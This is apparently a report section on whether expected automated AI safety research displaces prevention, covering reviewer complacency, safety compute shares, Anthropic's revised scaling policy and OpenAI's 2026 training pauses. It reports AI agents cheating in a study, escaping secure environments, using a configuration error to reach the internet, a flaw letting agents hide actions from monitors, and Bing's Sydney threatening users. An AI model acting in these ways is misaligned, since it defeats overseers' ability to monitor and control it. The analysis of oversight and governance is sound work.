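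A false sense of security can also arise when a technique works, but only on today's systems, because people see few problems and conclude that AI in general is safe. Guest and colleagues illustrate this with Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft could apparently have made it behave better with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

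Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft didn't use a technique to make Bing polite. The technique might not have worked on more capable systems, so a polite Bing could have given people false confidence about the future. Bing's rudeness made many more people aware of the alignment problem and did little harm.

That may be true of Bing, but it would be a poor rule for developers, who can't count on the next failure being harmless. A company could get most of the same benefit by fixing the problem, publishing examples of the original behaviour and explaining why the fix might not last.

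The third way is "safety-washing", in which a company does safety work mainly to improve its reputation or avoid regulation. Automated research could make this easier, because AI is currently best at problems where results can be scored, and companies can easily advertise a rising score.

In a footnote, Guest and colleagues add that people may forget the risks that a technique doesn't address. A model might refuse to give advice about dangerous viruses but still help with other pathogens. Similarly, a company could truthfully announce that its agents had reduced all ten failures in the August study and leave the public thinking that its model was safe in every other way.

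They recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems, since auditors have less reason to want a release. They also want researchers to say whether a technique is likely to work on more capable systems. The August study does this reasonably well, since its title and list of limitations both restrict the claim.

### When the AI is usually right

Reviewers can also grow careless because the AI has a good record. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this automation complacency.

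In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers were supposed to notice any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. When watching for faults was their only task, they did very well in both cases.

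Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of 74 studies, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, found that heavy workloads, complicated tasks and time pressure contributed to people relying too heavily on automated advice. A researcher who has to check hundreds of AI-written papers before a rival releases its next model would face all three. The review also found that training people and holding them accountable for their decisions could help.

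Complacency among reviewers can cancel out an improvement in the AI. Suppose one AI-written paper in ten has a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, so 2% of papers have a serious error that gets through. If the AI improves until only one paper in 20 has a serious error, but reviewers relax and catch only a third of them, that figure rises to 3.3%. If the AI improved until only one paper in 100 had a serious error, the figure would be 0.7% even with the relaxed reviewers.

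These detection rates may not apply to reviewing research, which differs from watching gauges and gives the reviewer more time to think. A developer could measure its own reviewers' detection rate with an exercise proposed by Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Running the exercise regularly would show how many errors reviewers miss and might keep them alert.

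### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that some safety measures could do harm even when they work. They assume that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful system will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let AI become more powerful before then. If so, safety work postpones the failure but makes it worse, much as strengthening a dam that will eventually burst lets more water build up behind it.

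The last assumption fits the plan for automated safety research well, because the plan is meant to make each stronger agent safe enough to use. The assumption that failure is certain is much more doubtful, but the argument can hold without it. As a made-up example, suppose a system without safety work fails early and does 10 units of harm, while one with safety work might fail later and do 1,000. Safety work then reduces the expected harm only if it brings the chance of the later failure below 1%.

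One objection is that developers don't have to keep making AI more powerful. They could use safety research to make a system of limited power reliable and then stop. They could also prepare for failure, for example by keeping the ability to shut a system down, so that harm grows less steeply with power. Cappelen and colleagues consider similar replies, that people can avoid failure or limit the damage, and think each faces serious difficulties.

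A further objection is that an early failure prevents a later one only if people respond to it. If a company just patches the system after the early failure and carries on, the world could suffer 10 units of harm now and 1,000 later. The argument for holding back safety work therefore works best where a small failure would persuade people to stop or change course, and holding back gains nothing where it wouldn't.

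The argument also applies less to safety research that reveals failures than to research that suppresses them. Training a model to stop saying alarming things may hide a problem until the model is more powerful, whereas a better monitor for cheating reveals the problem while the model is still weak.

### Research that finds failures

The main reply to the worry about false assurance is that agents that look for failures may make people more cautious, provided someone publishes what they find. Carlsmith points out that even if human-level research turned out not to be enough to align a superintelligence, automated research would still be useful because it could produce evidence of this and help motivate a different response.

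Some research on automation already provides this kind of evidence. The August study reported cheating by its own agents, and HackBench showed that even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the cheating commands on average. The August study also proposes tools for finding problems, such as a model that predicts which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI, and a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

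But evidence of danger doesn't persuade everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is small can dismiss a test failure as artificial, or take its discovery as proof that the safety process works. Results would be harder to explain away if a sceptic and a worried expert agreed on an experiment in advance and said publicly which result would change their minds.

Companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that a failure can lead to restraint when outsiders know about it. If OpenAI's automated researchers had found the same weakness in a private test, the company could have acted before the break-in, but it could also have kept the result to itself.

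## Where compute, staff and money for safety go

AI companies decide how much safety research to do and whether to publish the results. If they are putting less effort into prevention because they expect AI to automate safety research, some of the effect should appear in how they divide their computing power, staff and money. Few of these figures are public, and those that are measure different things.

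### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of resources for safety in 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

This was a fixed amount of computing power, and OpenAI did not promise a share of whatever it acquired later. A company whose computing power tripled every year could keep such a promise while safety's share fell from a fifth to about 7% after one year and less than 1% after three.

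OpenAI seems not to have kept even this version of the promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike, who resigned that month as the team broke up, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

This is weak evidence of mitigation deterrence, because the team's job was to build the automated researcher, and anyone counting on that researcher had a good reason to fund the team. A simpler explanation is that the chips went to products and capability research, which also needed them.

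The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger share than OpenAI did. In 2024 they called for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Their proposal covers all R&D spending, including salaries, while OpenAI's pledge covered only computing power. Because the proposal also counts spending on ethical use, a company could meet it while spending much less than a third of its R&D budget on alignment research.

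### What Anthropic discloses

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing its own figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute.

About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For R&D that AI carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because work that helped safety and capabilities equally was counted as capability work. Safety work included alignment, model testing and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

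Together, the two shares reveal something about the rest of the R&D. If AI carried out a quarter of it, measured by computing power, then safety's share of the other three-quarters was 4%, since

0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%.

If AI carried out half of the work, the other half included no safety work. AI-driven work was therefore much more focused on safety than the rest, probably because the rest includes huge training runs. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models.

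One week is also a very small sample. Suppose a company normally uses 6 units of computing power for safety and 94 for other R&D, then starts a training run that needs another 50. Safety's share drops from 6% to 4%, although nobody has cut safety work.

Anthropic's stock-market filing, which it made public in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, puts its computing power in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the total as follows, with its own estimates for free access and for training, research and internal use:

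| Use of computing power | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Training, research and internal use grew from about half of the total to about two-thirds. A draft of the filing did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft said that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers.

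Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million of computing power for safety in six months. This estimate is crude because it applies a figure from one week in July to the six months before it and treats all internal use as R&D.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides to divide them. Those decisions would be more informative than the totals. A manager who cut back a safety project because they expected AI to do the work more cheaply soon might say so in a budget meeting, but that reason would not appear in a financial statement.

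R&D made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to figures that Gan collects. The figures don't separate safety from the rest. The drop in R&D's share probably has more to do with serving a fast-growing number of customers than with any decision about research.

### Which safety research companies do

Before companies disclosed any of this, outsiders counted papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted them by topic:

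| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how people's feedback trains AI | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
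| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 |

Two topics accounted for more than 60% of the papers. Human feedback, the largest, is also commercially useful because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their developers.

Delaney and colleagues examined how research on each safety topic could benefit companies through a better reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. They concluded that companies' incentives to work on three neglected topics were unlikely to grow much: safety by design, deliberately misaligned models, and interactions between AI systems. If companies postpone safety research until AI can do it, they will probably postpone topics like these first, because they lose least by waiting. A count of all safety papers might not show this change.

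Paper counts miss work that companies don't publish, and they go out of date quickly. Between 2022 and mid-2024 the three companies published nothing on controlling AI that may be misaligned. By August 2026 Anthropic was using an automated monitor to check every action of about 30,000 research and engineering agents before the action took effect, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Much of the work on such a monitor is engineering that may never appear in a paper.

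The newer figures on computing power can include unpublished work, but a single share for safety doesn't show which problems a company is working on. Anthropic's 6% could be mostly research on superintelligence or mostly routine pre-release tests.

### Money from outside the companies

Companies would probably spend too little on safety research even if nobody expected to automate it. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, gives several reasons in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025): safety research has large upfront costs, much of the benefit goes to others, and a race for market share encourages companies to favour capabilities.

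Suppose a safety technique would cost 10 to develop and be worth 4 to each of five companies. Together they would gain 20, but if rivals can copy the technique, no company has a reason to pay for it alone. A government or charity can pay for such work because it doesn't need to profit from it.

Outside funders have much less money than the companies. Open Philanthropy, long the largest charitable funder in the field, invited proposals for technical safety research in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment research fund that July. The $40 million is about a ninth of the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety computing in half a year. But a grant can achieve more than the same amount spent on chips if it pays for theory or for people's time.

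Total funding for "AI safety" can also hide the shift that critics worry about, since it may combine technical research with work on regulation and campaigns for a slowdown. Suppose a charity gives $60 million to technical research and $40 million to governance and advocacy. If it comes to expect that AI will solve alignment and moves $20 million from governance and advocacy to automated research, its AI safety funding will still total $100 million, but the share for governance and advocacy will have halved.

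Money can move towards prevention too, as it did when ARIA turned from developing AI capabilities to tools for checking systems.

### Will companies give their AI researchers to safety?

Current spending may indicate how companies will use automated researchers. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, Michael Dickens points out that AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. He asks why, if it will make sense to have most human-level AIs work on alignment, it doesn't make sense to have most human researchers work on it now. He expects companies to assign almost all of their AI researchers to capabilities, as they do with human ones.

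A company could reply that today's systems are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when they are nearly dangerous. Dickens doubts this because he thinks companies are already behaving recklessly. He also expects the first company to build human-level AI to be at most a few months ahead of its closest rival, so it will have the same excuse for pressing on that it has today.

If Dickens is right, companies could use AI for other work even when it is able to help with safety research. People who had put off prevention because they expected that help would then not get it.

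One reader of his essay replied that a company doesn't have to raise the share of its resources that it gives to alignment. If it gives 5% now and still gives 5% when it has human-level AI, that 5% will produce far more research. The extra labour would arrive just as more capable systems made alignment harder and more important.

The same reader thought AI labour might speed up safety research more than capability research. People can do much safety research as pure theory, whereas capability research needs many experiments on expensive chips, so extra researchers might soon have to wait for computing power. Alignment might also have a solution that keeps working as systems improve, while capability research looks more like an endless search for better algorithms.

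A simple formula shows how much the need for chips could matter. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to

L<sup>a</sup> × C<sup>1−a</sup>,

where L is labour, C is computing power, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when labour matters more. AI then multiplies labour by 100 in both fields, and computing power stays the same. If a is 0.3 for capability research and 0.7 for safety research, capability research speeds up about 4 times and safety research about 25 times. Safety research gains roughly sixfold on capability research without any change in its share of the company's resources. If a is 0.5 for both, both speed up tenfold and safety research gains nothing.

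Nobody knows the true values, and some safety research needs many chips. Anthropic's researchers have tried to list the "features" inside Claude 3 Sonnet, which are roughly the concepts the model uses. They thought finding all of them with their method would take much more computing power than it took to train the model. Dickens added that Anthropic says it needs the most advanced systems to study safety. If so, alignment experiments will keep getting more expensive. He agreed that 5% might be enough, but thought it probably wouldn't be.

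Safety research could also be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

Another reader asked why a company would spend the 5% at all. It might pay for alignment only where misalignment visibly interferes with its other work. For example, companies have a strong commercial reason to stop their agents from obeying instructions hidden in a web page, because customers won't trust an agent that does. They have much less reason to study a kind of scheming that no customer has noticed. Safety's share could then stay at 5% while the research most relevant to superintelligence got almost nothing.

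Anthropic's figures are an early test of Dickens's prediction. In the sample week, 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D went to safety. That is double safety's share of all R&D, but the other 88% went to other work, which is close to what he expected. Today's agents are not yet human-level researchers, so the company could still change course, but its business gives it a reason not to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the stock-market filing as making automated AI development the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

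A late switch to safety is more feasible than Dickens's comparison with human researchers suggests. A company can't easily turn hundreds of capability researchers into alignment researchers, because they have spent years specialising, but it could reassign copies of an AI system in an afternoon. It could also switch the copies back just as quickly when a rival catches up.

### Why the figures are hard to interpret

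Safety and capability research overlap so much that some people reject the distinction. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *nicholas decker in hell*, thinks alignment research "is simply capabilities research". He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers fix one small problem after another without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits his view, since researchers first developed it for safety and it also made chatbots far more useful.

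People who accept the distinction still have to decide where to draw the line. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that governments or companies could use to limit capability research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company escape the limit by relabelling its work. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible.

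This makes sense for limiting how fast AI improves but would be a poor way to detect displacement. A company could stop all its theoretical alignment work, which uses staff time but very little compute, and the share of compute it reports using for safety would barely change.

The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what a company might disclose, with 64% going to capability R&D, 4% to other R&D, 19% to customers and 4% to classifiers that screen what the AI does. The rest is mostly idle. Safety gets at most 4% if it means only research, and up to 8% if it also includes the classifiers. A company that changed its definition from one year to the next could appear to double its safety effort.

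Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount spent on it rises. If, hypothetically, safety had received 12% of Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and 6% a year later, then based on the totals in the company's filing, spending on safety would have risen from $144 million to about $360 million.

Whether that would be good news depends on how safety research works. If there is a fixed list of problems, the total matters most, and the company is solving them faster than before. If every stronger model brings new problems, the share matters more, because capability research is creating problems faster too. Gan takes the second view in his main model, where safety knowledge grows with safety's share of computing power, whatever the total.

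Automation also moves spending from staff to computing power. The nine copies of Claude that beat two human researchers at training a strong model with a weak teacher used roughly $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human participants in its August study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have cost about $17,000. If a company replaced such people with agents, its safety payroll would shrink and its computing bill would grow by a similar amount. The change would look like a cut to someone who counted only staff and like an expansion to someone who counted only computing power.

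### Which data would show displacement

Staff, computing power and results are therefore much more informative together than separately. In a company that expects to automate its safety research, they might change in several ways:

| Safety staff | AI work on safety | Results in independent tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | More | As good or better | AI has successfully replaced some human labour |
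| Fewer | More | Worse | The company relied on AI too soon |
| Fewer | No change | Worse | The company is waiting for AI, or cares less about safety |
| More, but growing more slowly than capability staff | More | Better, but further behind capabilities | Safety is growing too slowly, for whatever reason |

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, and data on them would fill in much of this table. The metrics include the number of researchers, how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and how much of its R&D budget goes to capital, such as chips, instead of labour. Chan and colleagues particularly want companies to track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capability research, and they suggest staff surveys as one of the easier ways to start.

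Data on how safety researchers spend their time could reveal changes that headcount and salary data would miss. If AI agents take on 20 hours of a researcher's weekly work, she might use that time to check the agents' work or study a neglected problem, or her manager might move her to capability research for half the week.

Outsiders would need a way to verify companies' figures on computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips are doing what the company claims and that the company has no undisclosed chips. Lifland mainly wants to make a slowdown enforceable, but the same reports would show whether the share of computing power going to safety was falling.

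Even with audited figures, researchers couldn't tell why safety's share of resources was falling. They could separate the effects of seat-belt laws from other trends because American states passed the laws at different times. Here, they would need to compare companies that expect automated safety research with similar companies that don't. If safety's share fell from 10% to 7% in the first group and from 10% to 9% in the second, the expectation might account for two percentage points of the first group's three-point drop.

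Only a handful of companies lead in AI, and several have similar plans, so a good comparison group may not exist. There is also no good "before" period, because OpenAI adopted its plan in 2023 and Anthropic's published figures on safety computing cover a week in 2026. A study of what changed when OpenAI announced its research intern would have trouble isolating the announcement's effect, because the company was also tightening its security at the time after the Hugging Face break-in.

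The most direct approach may be to survey the people who set the budgets. Researchers could ask safety managers how many people and chips they would have requested if they had expected no help from AI over the next two years, and whether anyone had refused a request because they expected AI to do the work soon. Managers might not answer candidly, and they might misjudge what they would have done. But a record of refused requests, with the reasons given at the time, would be much better evidence than a falling percentage.

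A safety budget also leaves out most of the cost of restraint. A company that delays a model by three months loses revenue but may not spend any more on safety. If relying on automated safety research made companies less willing to hold back, the change would appear in their release dates and in whether they kept their promises.

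## What companies and governments did with their safety commitments

In 2026, while AI systems were taking over more safety research, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause development and OpenAI paused training twice. Both companies published their reasons, so readers can check whether they cited the prospect of AI doing the safety work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a voluntary set of safety rules that matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

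Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to carrying out the industry-wide measures alone.

Anthropic retained some narrower promises about "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could achieve in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

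| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
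| Rivals are close behind and some can't show that their models are safe | No promise to delay |

The last situation is probably the most likely if, as Dickens expects, the leader is only a few months ahead.

### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

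Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change: its capability levels had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the strictest requirements alone. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available by the time longer studies finished.

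Anthropic does not list the prospect of automated safety research among its reasons. In the policy, it treats automated research mainly as a source of danger. A model that could automate AI research would call for some of the strictest safeguards, partly because AI might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments. In that case, Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

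Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the change at Anthropic, sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risks very well, perhaps because AI greatly speeds up safety research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also sees a real chance that they will be left with an educated guess, and he uses this uncertainty to argue against fixed promises. He doesn't argue that help from AI makes a pause unnecessary, though someone who hopes for that help may find a promise to pause less appealing.

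The timing also suggests that recent advances in automation did not start the change. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, before the 2026 experiments in which Claude did alignment research. But the hope of automating research predates his push, so it could still have contributed.

A simpler explanation is that keeping the promise would have hurt the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause, potentially of years, or a comparable slowdown. He thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good while rivals continued.

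Karnofsky also argues that the promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. Staff knew that finding a model too dangerous could force the company to stop, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it wasn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but the pressure worried him. Any promise that a company enforces on itself has this serious problem. Anthropic could also have addressed it by letting outsiders decide whether a model was too dangerous.

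The new policy gives outsiders a smaller role. It requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers publish their criticism but can't stop a model.

The effect of dropping the promise to pause depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would slow down much because of a policy like this. If there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would have paused for a year, dropping the promise reduced the expected pause by about 18 days. If the chance was 50%, the reduction was six months. Anthropic had also always been able to revise the policy, and had said that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments.

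### Where Anthropic's plans rely on AI

In place of the promise, Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It doesn't have to delay a model if it misses a target. Karnofsky thinks staff still have a strong incentive to meet the goals, because missing them could lead to embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews, though he thinks the threat of having to stop training is a stronger incentive.

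In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had outperformed people at one preventive task. It had been paying outsiders to look for ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It then built an automated system to do the same job and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

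Anthropic ran and judged this comparison itself. If the result holds up, AI has strengthened a preventive measure, because the company can find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic also wants AI to investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, and to search its internal records for signs of sabotage by staff or other AI systems.

In the same update, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal. Under that goal, it had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately flawed models less than it intended. It wrote that it was reconsidering which goals would be most effective for alignment, and did not cite automated research as a reason.

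Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but only if the check would probably have found a problem if there were one. If one training example in 10,000 were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful examples about 90% of the time. Anthropic doesn't give its sample size, so outsiders can't tell how reassuring the clean result was.

In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, so it is treating automation as a deadline for prevention rather than postponing prevention until AI can do it. But the target date for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027, so automation could arrive before those improvements are complete.

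Anthropic can easily change these plans. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions published between version 3.0 and July 2026. Being able to revise a policy helps a company correct mistakes, but it also means outsiders can't rely on the policy to restrain the company.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and early autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work after AI agents accessed computer systems they were not supposed to reach. Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

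OpenAI's first training pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its model Astra might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

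OpenAI shifted resources towards safety at the same time, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It had to move much of its research on Astra into more secure computing environments before resuming it, and it prioritized safety and alignment work in the move.

OpenAI's slowdown shows that a company can expect AI to take over safety work and still slow down. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it expected "models to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. It called this crucial because the safeguards could then improve as fast as the models did.

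OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its secure environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

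The agents may have shortened or lengthened the pause. Suppose people would have needed 110 days to run the same tests. If OpenAI would have waited for them to finish, automation shortened the pause by 99 days. If OpenAI would have waited only 11 days anyway, automation let it test much more thoroughly in that time. The agents also found problems that OpenAI then had to fix, which probably delayed the restart.

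OpenAI used outside reviewers as well as its own agents. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed its internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

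### Restrictions that outlasted the pauses

When OpenAI resumed training, it kept its most advanced models off the live internet. It built an offline collection of web pages for them to practise on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained how good they must be.

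Monitoring may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses did. The company estimates that its new monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work they monitor. With a fixed number of chips, it could do about 17% less of that work, equivalent to losing two months a year. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. The comparison is rough, because the pauses and the monitoring cover different work and OpenAI can buy more chips. Still, counting only the pauses would miss a large part of the resources OpenAI puts into prevention.

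OpenAI also wants developers to have written safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and nuclear plants already use safety cases. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI, and describes them as a goal to build towards.

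OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as one the company was holding back until it could meet the company's safety standards. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's new requirements slow releases.

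Commercial interest could explain some of this restraint. A model that ignores its limits would sell badly, and another public break-in could drive away OpenAI's customers, so even a purely self-interested company might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI tightened its rules while it was preparing to announce its automated research intern, and kept tightening them afterwards. These decisions are strong evidence that relying on automated safety research doesn't always make companies relax their precautions. But the incidents gave OpenAI a powerful reason to tighten its rules, and we don't know whether it would have paused for longer if it had expected no help from AI.

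### What governments did

No government appears to have given the prospect of AI doing safety work as its reason for postponing a rule. When President Trump opposed new limits on AI in September 2026, he argued for trusting a leader rather than a technical fix, saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*).

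On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it could still be useful if auditors find problems and publish them.

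According to Anthropic, the European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York have started to require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky thinks no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause in defined circumstances.

Anthropic has proposed stricter rules that would require developers of the most capable models to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research and development. Developers would also have to show how they had reduced these risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act. Anthropic has also said that by 15 January 2027 it will either propose ways for governments to limit the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Its reason is that automated research could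 make AI progress too fast for governments and safety measures to keep up.

Anthropic has asked for more binding oversight while weakening its own promises. Karnofsky considers this consistent, because he thinks one company can't keep the risk low alone. A critic quoted in the comments on his post accused him of a "shirking-of-responsibility stance on government regulations". The criticism has some merit, because companies influence what governments do. Karnofsky has observed that it is much easier for governments to require what companies already do. If no company promises to pause, a rule requiring pauses will look more radical.

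He recognises that regulators could conclude from the change that companies don't mean what they say about safety, so there is no point in writing it into law. They could also decide that companies can't manage the danger alone and need rules that apply to everyone. A regulator could reach either conclusion without expecting AI to solve alignment.

### Is safety research an excuse to continue?

Anthropic writes in its policy that if responsible developers paused alone, they would "lose their ability to do safety research". The company therefore treats safety research as a reason to remain among the leading AI developers. This is a version of the excuse that Carlsmith calls "cover", although Anthropic's argument concerns safety research in general, not automated safety research in particular.

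The policy also gives this reasoning a formal role. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, it may still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish an analysis that covers any benefits of advancing AI further, which could include its own ability to contribute to safety research. The more valuable Anthropic expects that research to be, the more easily it can justify building the next model.

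Suppose a company's new model would add 10 units of expected harm and bring 6 units of other benefits. The company would hold back. If it also expects the model to do safety research worth 5 units, the total benefit rises to 11 and it goes ahead. If the research turns out to be worth only 1 unit, the decision leaves the world 3 units worse off.

An honest estimate could justify going ahead, since the research might really be worth 5. But the company benefits from a high estimate and can't easily check it. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve decisions that rely heavily on how little risk its models add. This provides some protection if the board and the trust are willing to refuse.

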